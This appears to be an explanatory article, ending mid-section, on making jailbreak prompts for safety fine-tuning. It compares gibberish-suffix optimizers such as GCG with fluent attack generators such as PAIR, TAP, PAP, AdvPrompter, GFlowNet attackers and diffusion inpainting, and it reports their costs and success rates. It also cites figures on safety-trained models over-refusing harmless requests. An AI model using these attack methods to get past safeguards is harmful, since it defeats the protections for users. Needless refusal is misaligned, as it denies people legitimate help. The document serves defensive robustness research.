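# Fluency and cost in adversarial prompts used as safety fine-tuning data

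## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on adversarial prompts?

Developers fine-tune language models on adversarial prompts to make them harder to misuse. A language model continues a prompt by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), outputting one, and repeating. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input that a person wrote or a program optimized to make a safety-trained model answer a request it should refuse. Developers collect these prompts, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs.

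Some adversarial prompts are harmful requests followed by a gibberish suffix, an unreadable string of tokens that an optimizer found. Others are fluent attacks, which read as ordinary text, such as a role-play, a pretext, or a persuasive paraphrase. Both kinds can make a model misbehave, but they differ in the resources needed to produce them and, it seems, in what a model learns by refusing them.

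### Refusal training and its gaps

Before developers fine-tune a chat model on adversarial prompts, they give it simpler safety training. They show it harmful requests with refusals as the desired answers, or reward it for refusing, until it reliably answers a request for bomb-making instructions with a short apology. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model either complies in full or refuses outright. The decision can depend on wording. OpenAI's o3, a model with this training, fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance but refused the same question when its wording was more openly suspicious.

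*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why disguises work. It defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′, and it attributes the success of such attacks to two weaknesses. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, so if an attacker gets it to begin with enthusiastic agreement, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, covers far more than the safety data does. A large model learns in pretraining to follow requests written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but its safety data probably included no refusals of such requests.

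In 2023, attacks built on these ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 requests that Wei and colleagues drew from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's failures). Both models are long superseded, but the diagnosis is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sorts failures under the same two headings. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that even adversarially trained models comply with harmful requests when someone translates them or puts them in the past tense.

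Adding disguised requests to the safety data is an obvious remedy for mismatched generalization. Frontier developers now do this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new robustness training for a rise in refusals on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI also protects Astra against misuse with classifiers and offline abuse detection.

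### From an attack to a training example

To make one training example, a developer picks a harmful request from a list, runs an attack with it against the model that will later be fine-tuned (the target model), keeps the resulting prompt, and pairs it with a refusal. The refusal can be a fixed sentence or come from the model itself. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, pairs 100 plain harmful requests with jailbroken versions and trains the model to give each jailbroken version the same refusal it already gives the plain one. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has accepted a wider range of answers. Yuan and colleagues explain that its reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a refusal that offers safe alternatives earns more than a flat no.

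The developer then mixes these examples with harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, combined 256 safety examples with 1,024 ordinary instructions. Bigger projects also add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls these "borderline prompts", and Meta's engineers tuned their proportion by experiment. *LLM360 K2* (2025) likewise builds its safety data from direct attacks, adversarial attacks and over-refusal prompts.

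When OpenAI described its attacker model GPT-Red in July 2026, it wrote that human red-teaming yields useful examples but cannot generate the volume and diversity of attacks that training needs. Automated attackers supply the rest, which is why the cost of generating a prompt matters.

### The training objective

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form, which researchers carried over from work on image classifiers:

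$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\hat{x}\,\in\,\mathcal{N}(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\hat{x})\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a harmful request, and N(x) for the set of disguised versions of x that the attacker may use. The loss L is high when the model answers harmfully. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the disguise that raises L the most for the current model. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts θ so that even this disguise fails. Gibberish and fluent training data come from different choices of N(x). *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) explains that N(x) may contain x followed by any string of k tokens, rephrasings of x, or small shifts in the numerical embeddings that the model uses to represent tokens. These shifts are called continuous attacks, and they usually don't correspond to any actual text.

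Nobody solves the inner problem exactly, because there are too many possible token strings to search. Attacks can also become outdated during training, since a prompt that worked on the original model may fail on the partly trained one, which may have new weaknesses. When Dékány and colleagues generated every training attack on the original Llama-3-8B, at least one test attack succeeded on 52.5% of harmful requests, compared with 25% when they generated attacks on the model as it changed. Fine-tuning on a fixed collection of adversarial prompts is therefore an approximation to the min-max problem that takes less compute but can leave the model more vulnerable to attack.

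The usual loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{ordinary}})}_{\text{utility}}$$

Minimizing the away term makes the harmful answer less probable, and minimizing the toward term makes the refusal more probable. The utility term rewards the model for still answering ordinary prompts well. Plain supervised fine-tuning on prompts and refusals, mixed with harmless data, uses only the toward and utility terms.

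The away term needs care because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability nears zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by suppressing an answer the model would already never give. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used −log(1 − p) for this term in their method R2D2, which levels off at zero once the harmful answer has become improbable. Hu and colleagues replace the utility term with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts have moved from their values before training. They give preventing collapse as one reason.

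Without a utility term in the training loss, a model that gives the same refusal to every input solves the problem perfectly, because no example in the data penalizes refusing. Gradient descent is therefore not pushed toward the more complicated rule that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

Mixing in ordinary data stops the model from learning to refuse everything, but it still refuses some harmless requests. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta found that these false refusals became more common as the share of safety data grew. Even with all the safety data included, the rate stayed near 0.05% on everyday requests, but it was much higher on borderline ones. Kim and Kim fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and complied with only 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest test set. When they deleted the stock apology from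 the training answers and kept the explanation of the harm, compliance with these requests rose to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

The attacks in the training data can also affect which harmless prompts a model refuses. *CHASE* (2026) describes a model trained against attacks that a reinforcement-learning attacker had found. On XSTest, the model complied with more than 60% of prompts in factual categories but refused more than 70% of those that involved figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. Jailbreaks often use fictional framings, and the model had learned this pattern and applied it to harmless prompts too.

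### Perplexity, readability and realism

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, and the exponential of that, about 2.8, is the text's perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If the last probability were 0.0001 instead, that one token would raise the perplexity to 20. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested gibberish suffixes 20 tokens long,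 in which few tokens follow naturally from the ones before. A filter that flags prompts with perplexity above some threshold is therefore a natural defence.

A prompt has low perplexity when a particular model predicts its text well, which does not guarantee that the prompt is readable or realistic. A single word repeated a hundred times soon becomes predictable and scores low, but it is not readable prose. A sensible question can score high if it is full of part numbers, misspellings or words from a language the scoring model was barely trained on. An attacker model may write three polished paragraphs of persuasion that are readable but that no user would ever type, while real attackers do send encoded text that no human can read at sight. A claim that fluent prompts make better training data may rest on low perplexity, readability or realism, and evidence for one does not automatically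 apply to the others.

### What a prompt costs

Researchers measure the cost of an attack in several units. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the number of model evaluations, which are the times an attacker's search runs a model on a candidate prompt. The attack they studied used 513,000 evaluations across two models. Queries are the natural unit when the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Query and evaluation counts are not closely comparable, because a query generates a whole answer token by token, while an evaluation may only score a short fixed string.

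GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG, the best-known optimizer for gibberish suffixes, took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU to attack a 7-billion-parameter model once. Their R2D2 training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. FLOPs are the number of arithmetic operations, which allows comparisons that don't depend on the hardware. Reading or writing one token takes very roughly two operations per parameter.

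Measuring cost in dollars puts all expenses in the same unit, including fees for an attacker model that runs on someone else's servers. Dékány and colleagues put the cost of the R2D2 run at $192, or $1.50 per GPU-hour. One of their own runs took 16 hours on a single newer H200 and cost about $80, or $5 per GPU-hour, so GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable. In amortized generation, a developer pays once to train an attacker model that then writes each new prompt cheaply, so the cost per prompt depends on how many prompts the developer wants.

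### How researchers score robustness

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. With N test prompts, a target model f and a classifier c that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the classifier and the length of the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model generated could by itself change the ASR by up to 30% under the keyword matching that earlier papers used. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

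A low ASR against one attack can also mislead, because a real attacker may try several. Dékány and colleagues introduced the at-least-one ASR, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in a test set succeeds. Against a Qwen2.5-14B model trained only on continuous attacks, the best single attack succeeded on 72.5% of requests, while at least one attack succeeded on 92.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a similar standard to repeated attempts. When an attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

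A held-out attack is a method that researchers use to test a model but not to make its training data. Without one, a good score may mean only that the model recognizes the attacks it was trained on. For the fixed jailbreak tests on Astra, OpenAI had a held-out attacker model generate half of the prompts.

All of these measures need to be read alongside over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Anthropic reports the two side by side in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Safer models don't necessarily over-refuse more, however. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests.

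Four test sets recur in this research. AdvBench, from 2023, is a list of rather generic harmful requests. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 of them and found half. HarmBench, from 2024, has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text-only and 410 are set aside for testing. JailbreakBench has 100 more. XSTest has 250 harmless requests for measuring over-refusal. Many experiments use only part of a set. Dékány and colleagues tested on 40 HarmBench requests, so a single changed answer moves their ASR by 2.5 percentage points.

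All these rates measure how well an attack works or how well a model resists, not how useful the attack is as training data. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked ten kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B by ASR and by how much they improved the model's defences. Optimized suffixes came first by ASR but seventh by improvement to defences. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model, yet it came second by improvement. The defence consisted of examples placed in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, so the order might change under training. Still, the most successful attacks may be a poor choice of training data. A better choice depends on whether a filter would have caught the prompts anyway, whether people attacking deployed models send similar prompts, and whether a model that learns to refuse them also refuses unfamiliar attacks.

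## How are gibberish and fluent attacks generated?

An attack generator scores candidate prompts and searches for ones that score well. Nearly all generators score a prompt by how readily the target model complies with it, so gibberish suffixes and fluent attacks are often optimized for the same goal. They differ because only some scoring methods and search procedures keep the text close to ordinary language. The search also accounts for most of the compute, since testing a candidate usually means running the target model on it.

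### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request x as it is and looks for a suffix q that minimizes

$$-\log p_\phi(y\mid x,q)$$

where φ stands for the target model's parameters and y for a short affirmative opening that restates the request. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and nothing after the opening counts. Zou and colleagues chose this goal because a request has many possible harmful answers, and the model may be more likely to give some other answer than any one the attacker specifies. They relied on the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues describe: a model that has begun to agree tends to carry on. The opening restates the request because a search that only had to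 make the word "Sure" likely could succeed with a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke.

A token can only be swapped for another token, whereas a pixel in an image can be adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GCG uses gradients to guess which swaps are worth trying. One backward pass through the target model estimates how the loss would change for every possible token at every position in the suffix. These estimates are rough, because a swap is a large change and the gradient describes small ones. GCG therefore shortlists tokens for each position, draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, and runs the target model on each resulting prompt to find its true loss. It makes the best swap and repeats the process.

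The test runs are forward passes, which Zou and colleagues describe as by far the largest part of the computation. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran GCG as a baseline in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, using 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 forward passes for one request. AutoPrompt, an older optimizer, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. With this restriction, AutoPrompt made the open model Vicuna produce an exact target string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

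The loss doesn't depend on whether the suffix is readable. A string of words and a string of punctuation and code fragments have the same loss if they make the opening equally likely. Because there are far more unreadable strings than readable ones, the search is unlikely to end at one a person could read.

GCG can also optimize one suffix for many requests and several models at once by adding up their losses. An attacker can reuse that suffix on new requests, but the method is less useful to a developer who wants varied training examples, because the whole search yields only one new string.

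### Writing a suffix token by token

One way to get readable suffixes is to add a penalty for unlikely text to GCG's loss. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Vicuna-7B. The average perplexity of the suffixes fell from 287,884 to 1,143, but the median for ordinary user prompts was 126. One reason perplexity stayed high is that GCG still chose its shortlists using only the attack gradient, so they often contained no readable tokens. Another is that GCG edits a string of fixed length, and changing an early word can change the meaning of the sentence so that later words no longer fit.

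Zhu and colleagues' method, AutoDAN, instead builds the suffix from left to right, as a language model generates text. For each possible next token, it adds a gradient-based attack score to the log-probability the token has under a language model. It shortlists the 512 tokens with the best totals, tests each one by running the target model, and randomly draws one of the high scorers. It repeats this until the top choice stops changing, then fixes the token and moves to the next position. The suffixes had an average perplexity of 12 on Vicuna-7B.

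A useful side effect of adding the two scores is that the attack influences the text mainly where the language leaves room for a choice. If ten words each have a probability of 0.1 of coming next, their log-probabilities are equal, so even a small difference in attack score decides which one scores highest. If one word has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.001, their log-probabilities differ by 6.9, and the same small difference does not change their order. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the word "by", which many words can follow, and the fragment "by inject", which almost has to continue with "ing".

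Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, wrote the combined goal as one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)=\underbrace{-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{1}{t}\log p_\phi(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})}_{\text{attack loss}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\log p_\eta(q_t\mid x,q_{<t})\Big)}_{\text{fluency penalty}}$$

The attack loss resembles GCG's, except that the factor 1/t gives the most weight to the first tokens of the opening, which most strongly influence the rest of the reply. The fluency penalty uses a separate language model, with parameters η, that has had no safety training. For a suffix of a given length, a lower penalty means lower perplexity. The weight λ sets the tradeoff between attack strength and natural text, and when λ is zero, only the attack loss remains.

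Paulus and colleagues' search procedure, AdvPrompterOpt, also builds the suffix from left to right, but it needs no gradients. An attacker model suggests the next tokens, and the procedure runs the target model on each suggestion to compute the loss. Because the attacker is a language model, its suggestions are mostly readable even before the penalty applies. Paulus and colleagues count 48 candidates per token, compared with 2,048 for Zhu's AutoDAN, which tests 512 in each of about four rounds. However, their full algorithm extends four partial suffixes in parallel by default and draws 48 candidates for each, or about 192 per token, which is still less than a tenth of AutoDAN's number.

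Paulus and colleagues conclude that gradients are not crucial for finding readable attacks. They suggest that a gradient is a poor guide because it describes the loss only near the current token, while the alternatives are separate words, few of them readable. Searching without gradients depends on a good attacker model, though. Before training, AdvPrompterOpt found worse suffixes than AutoDAN, and it caught up only as the attacker model learned to suggest promising tokens.

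Even with a fluency penalty, suffixes can be less fluent against targets that are harder to attack, because the search selects less natural suffixes when few natural ones work. AdvPrompter's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12 against Vicuna-7B but 87 against Llama-2-7B-chat, which was much harder to attack, even though Paulus and colleagues made the penalty's weight, λ, 50% larger for Llama 2. In their tests, the perplexity of suffixes from Zhu's AutoDAN also rose, from 76 to 374.

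Fluent text can also change what the prompt asks for. In one of AdvPrompter's examples, the suffix turned a request for help with cyberbullying into a question about recognizing it. The target model gave a harmless answer, and a keyword check counted the attack as a success because the reply contained no refusal. If a developer paired that prompt with a refusal, the example would train the model to refuse a reasonable question. A gibberish suffix is less likely to cause this problem because it adds no readable meaning to the original request.

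### Genetic search over handwritten prompts

Two unrelated methods from 2023 are called AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now", a family of handwritten jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN uses gradients to write a suffix from scratch. Liu, Xu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) starts from a handwritten jailbreak and improves it with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. Papers often list "AutoDAN" in a results table without specifying there which one they mean. The AutoDAN baseline in AdvPrompter's experiments is Zhu's.

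Liu's method starts by having a language model rewrite the handwritten prompt in many ways to form the first population. Each prompt's fitness is the log-probability that the target model assigns to an affirmative opening, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. The fittest prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm chooses parents from the rest, with a probability that rises with fitness, then produces new prompts by exchanging sentences between parents and having the language model rewrite some of the results.

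Liu and colleagues found that exchanging whole sentences soon stopped improving the prompts, so they added a search over words. The algorithm scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smoothed over the last two rounds, and substitutes high-scoring words for near-synonyms elsewhere. The search ends when the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or when the search reaches its limit on rounds.

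The fitness score has no fluency penalty. The prompts are readable because they descend from text that a person wrote, and because a language model or a synonym swap makes each change. The method needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients, and its computation goes into rewriting prompts and scoring the whole population in every round. Liu and colleagues keep new prompts close to the handwritten one because that one has already worked. This limits the method, since the results may share the original's basic trick even when their wording differs.

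### Attacker models that revise or paraphrase

A language model can also write the whole attack. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), Chao and colleagues tell an attacker model what harmful answer to obtain and ask it for a prompt. The target model replies, and a third model, the judge, decides whether the jailbreak succeeded. If it didn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes down what to improve, and tries again. Each attempt starts a new conversation with the target model. Chao and colleagues wrote different versions of the attacker model's instructions, based on logical appeals, endorsements by authorities, and role-play.

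PAIR needs only the target model's replies. In each attempt, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers and the judge assesses the answer, so most of the computation goes into generating text. In the 2023 experiments, successful attacks on Vicuna-13B took 10 queries on average, with a limit of 90. Chao and colleagues got good results by dividing those 90 queries among many short conversations instead of a few long ones, which suggests that trying different opening ideas was at least as useful as refining one idea.

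The judge's mistakes can end up in the training data, because the loop stops as soon as the judge labels an attack successful. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 matched the experts' vote most often, on 88% of replies, but labeled 16% of the unsuccessful attacks successful. The researchers chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier that matched the vote on only 76% of replies but mislabeled only 7% of the unsuccessful attacks.

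*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an extension of PAIR. At each step the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work before they reach the target model, then scores the replies to the rest and keeps the best prompts for the next step. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with 48% when it was limited to one variation per step. Without the discarding, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Discarded prompts still use compute, because the attacker model has to write them and the evaluator has to read them.

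Generating persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) requires no conversation with the target model. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to logic, expert endorsement and storytelling, and grouped them into 13 strategies. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using whichever technique they named. Fine-tuning was necessary because safety-trained models often refused to rewrite the requests, but it took only 100 to 230 examples. After that, each new prompt requires generating only one short piece of text.

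The plain version of PAP doesn't adapt to the target model. For a stronger attack, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the paraphraser again on prompts that had already worked and tried one technique after another. Within ten trials, this attack succeeded on more than 92% of requests against Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now superseded. A developer can control variety directly through the list of techniques, since the same request can be rewritten in 40 ways. But the data won't include kinds of attack missing from the list, such as encoded messages, unless someone adds them.

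PAIR, TAP and PAP have no fluency penalty either. Their attacker models write ordinary text by default, and no optimizer edits the tokens afterwards.

### Training an attacker model

PAIR and TAP start a new search for every request. Amortized generation avoids this, and AdvPrompter is an early example. Its training alternates between search and imitation:

1. For each harmful request in a batch, AdvPrompterOpt searches for a suffix with a low combined loss that the attacker model could plausibly have written itself.
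2. The suffix goes into a store that gives priority to successful attacks with low loss.
3. The attacker model is fine-tuned to predict suffixes from the store, given only the request.

A better attacker model produces better candidates for the next round of search, which then finds better suffixes for the model to imitate. Paulus and colleagues alternated between search and training because the suffix is made of discrete tokens, so they couldn't simply pass gradients from the target model back to the attacker model. They also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but left it out of the main comparison because it performed poorly. Most of the computation goes into the search during training. Afterwards, AdvPrompter generates a suffix one token at a time without using the target model.

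Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model without first searching for suffixes for it to imitate. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model replies, a classifier scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. But maximizing the average score does not reward variety, so once the attacker finds a prompt that always works, it can keep repeating it. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it is a serious problem for a developer who wants thousands of different training examples.

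Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, addressed it with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a model to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A reward-maximizing attacker model would always write the first. A GFlowNet attacker would write them 45%, 30% and 25% of the time. The reward that Lee and colleagues used for a prompt x is

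$$R(x)=\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{toxic}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor is high when a toxicity classifier rates the target model's replies y as toxic. The second is high when a reference language model assigns the prompt a high probability, so it acts as a fluency penalty. The constants β and γ set the weight of each factor. This attacker model writes the entire prompt, so it also determines which harmful subjects the data covers, whereas AdvPrompter disguises a request that the developer has chosen.

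For the model to sample prompts in proportion to reward, its probability for each prompt must equal R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute this sum, so Lee and colleagues estimate it during training. They also found the balance between β and γ hard to set. They therefore save every prompt from training that is both toxic and natural enough, then fine-tune the original language model on these prompts, weighting them equally. This second stage took less than 5% of the total training time. Most of the computation goes into the first stage, in which the target model has to write several replies to each new prompt.

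*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to estimate Z by comparing prompts in pairs. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the model should write it twice as often, whatever the value of Z. The attacker model found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier GFlowNet method, and 92% of its attempts succeeded.

Other recent attacker models are also trained with reinforcement learning, but with a different reward. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) had the attacker model write a group of prompts for the same request and compared each prompt's reward with the group's average. If every prompt in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. This is likely to happen often at the start, so they divided the training into stages. They first fine-tuned the attacker model on 2,000 examples of existing jailbreak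 strategies. They then rewarded it for writing varied prompts that still matched the request, as judged by a classifier, which guards against the change of meaning seen in AdvPrompter's cyberbullying example. Finally, they rewarded successful attacks, beginning with deliberately weakened copies of the target model and moving to stronger ones. On Llama-3-8B, the full method had an ASR of 58.5%, compared with 42% without the initial fine-tuning.

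Rewarding an attacker for variety doesn't always work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that attackers trained from the open model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning were more effective than the original model, but their successful attacks were slightly less varied on average. Adding a diversity reward improved both effectiveness and variety in some runs and made others collapse. Results are also mixed when the target model trains at the same time. According to *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), one project that trained both together reported varied attacks, while variety declined in another.

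### Why trained attackers can drift into gibberish

An attacker model starts out as a language model that writes fluent text, but it still needs a fluency penalty because reinforcement learning changes its parameters in whatever direction raises the reward, and the reward comes from an imperfect classifier. Kwon and colleagues explain that toxicity classifiers give meaningless text more or less random scores, often around 0.2 or 0.3. When real attacks rarely succeed, these scores may be the highest available, so the attacker model learns to write gibberish. If two meaningless strings score 0.2 and 0.3, a GFlowNet is trained to write the second 1.5 times as often as the first.

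The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty on the KL divergence between the attacker model and the language model it started from. Guo and colleagues include one in Jailbreak-R1's objective. The penalty discourages gibberish because the original model would rarely write it. It also discourages readable but unusual prompts, which may be the attacks a developer has not yet thought of.

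The reference-model factor in the GFlowNet reward has a similar drawback, because it favours short, conventional prompts as well as fluent ones. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts to which the classifier gave almost equal toxicity scores. The reference model assigned the shortest a probability more than 10²⁴ times that of either of the others, before the exponent 1/γ reduced the difference. Part of this gap comes from length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and so shrinks with every added word, whereas perplexity averages over the tokens.

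Kwon and colleagues replaced this factor with a test of each prompt's least likely tokens. If the average log-probability of those tokens under a reference model falls below a threshold, the reward becomes zero. Otherwise the prompt keeps its full reward, so readable but unusual prompts that pass aren't penalized. Because the test averages only the least likely tokens, the many ordinary tokens in a long prompt can't offset a few nonsense ones.

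### Filling in a prompt for a given answer

Most language models give the probability of an answer y for a prompt x. An attacker wants the reverse, a prompt that is likely to lead to a particular answer, and has to search because such a model offers no direct way to obtain it. Lüdke and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, avoided the search with a diffusion language model. This kind of model doesn't write from left to right. It can start with a sequence in which every token is masked and fill in the whole sequence over several rounds. Because it learns from complete texts, including prompts followed by answers, it learns the joint probability p(x, y). The probability of a prompt given an answer follows from Bayes' rule:

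$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)}$$

Lüdke and colleagues generate prompts without computing these probabilities. They put the beginning of a harmful answer in the second part of the sequence and let the diffusion model fill in the first part, restoring the answer after each round. The result is a prompt that could plausibly have come before that answer. They call the method inpainting, after the technique of filling in missing parts of an image.

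Each sample has some probability α of being a prompt that works on the target model. With N independent samples, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

If α is 5%, the chance that at least one of 50 samples succeeds is 92%. If α is 0.5%, that chance falls to 22%, and it takes about 500 samples to get back to 92%. Lüdke and colleagues argue that α should not be tiny, because language models learn from overlapping data and should largely agree about which prompts lead to which answers. Safety training weakens this agreement by making the target model refuse, so better-defended models need more samples. Even so, at least one inpainted prompt succeeded on 88% of requests against a Llama-3-8B model adversarially trained with MixAT, compared with 1% for GCG.

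Inpainting needs no fluency penalty because the diffusion model generates text like the text it was trained on. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, calls the method "nearly free" because it involves no optimization for each prompt, no training of an attacker and no access to the target model's parameters. Using it to make training data takes more work, because Hu and colleagues found that the samples varied in language quality and effectiveness. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, ran the target model on all of them, had a judge score the answers and kept the best 16, which left 1,600 training prompts from 100,000 candidates. This filtering again ties the data to one target model, because it selects the prompts that work best on that model.

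### Access, readability and cost compared

The access an attack needs matters less to developers than to outsiders, because developers have the parameters of their own models. But a method that doesn't need gradients runs the target model faster and with less memory, and a method that needs only the model's replies can also generate data by attacking other companies' models. The table lists the access each method needs while it searches or trains.

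| Method | Access to the target model | What makes the text readable | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Parameters, for gradients | Nothing | Testing token swaps, anew for each suffix |
| AutoDAN (Zhu's, gradient-based) | Parameters, for gradients | Next-token probability in the score | Testing about 2,048 candidates per token |
| AutoDAN (Liu's, genetic) | Output probabilities | Handwritten starting prompt and a rewriting model | Scoring a population in every round |
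| PAIR | Replies | Attacker model's ordinary writing | Text from attacker, target and judge |
| TAP | Replies | Attacker model's ordinary writing | Writing and evaluating many variations |
| PAP | None for the plain version | Paraphraser's ordinary writing | A small fine-tuning run, then one paraphrase per prompt |
| AdvPrompter | Output probabilities in training, none afterwards | Fluency penalty and attacker model's suggestions | Search during training |
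| GFlowNet attackers | Replies in training, none afterwards | Reference-model factor or a test of the least likely tokens | Target model's replies during training |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Replies in training, plus parameters to make weakened copies | KL penalty and initial fine-tuning | Target model's replies during training |
| Diffusion inpainting | None to generate, replies to filter | Diffusion model's ordinary writing | Sampling, then filtering on the target model |

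## Is gibberish really the cheaper kind of training data?

Gibberish is faster to produce than fluent prompts when both come from an optimizer built to find gibberish, because adding a fluency constraint leaves fewer strings that satisfy the search. But an attacker model, once trained, writes readable prompts in seconds, while the standard optimizer needs about 20 minutes for each gibberish suffix. These measurements date from 2023 to 2025, and most involve open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

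### Adding fluency to an existing optimizer

GCG takes a lot of compute even without a fluency constraint. In the 2023 setting that Jain and colleagues studied, GCG optimized a 20-token suffix for 500 steps against two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Guanaco, using 513,000 model evaluations. That is 513 evaluations per model at each step, presumably 512 to test candidate suffixes and one to compute the gradient. Jain and colleagues estimated that this is five to six orders of magnitude more compute than attacks on image classifiers use, since those can succeed with one to five gradient computations.

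They then kept the same compute budget and added a perplexity term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

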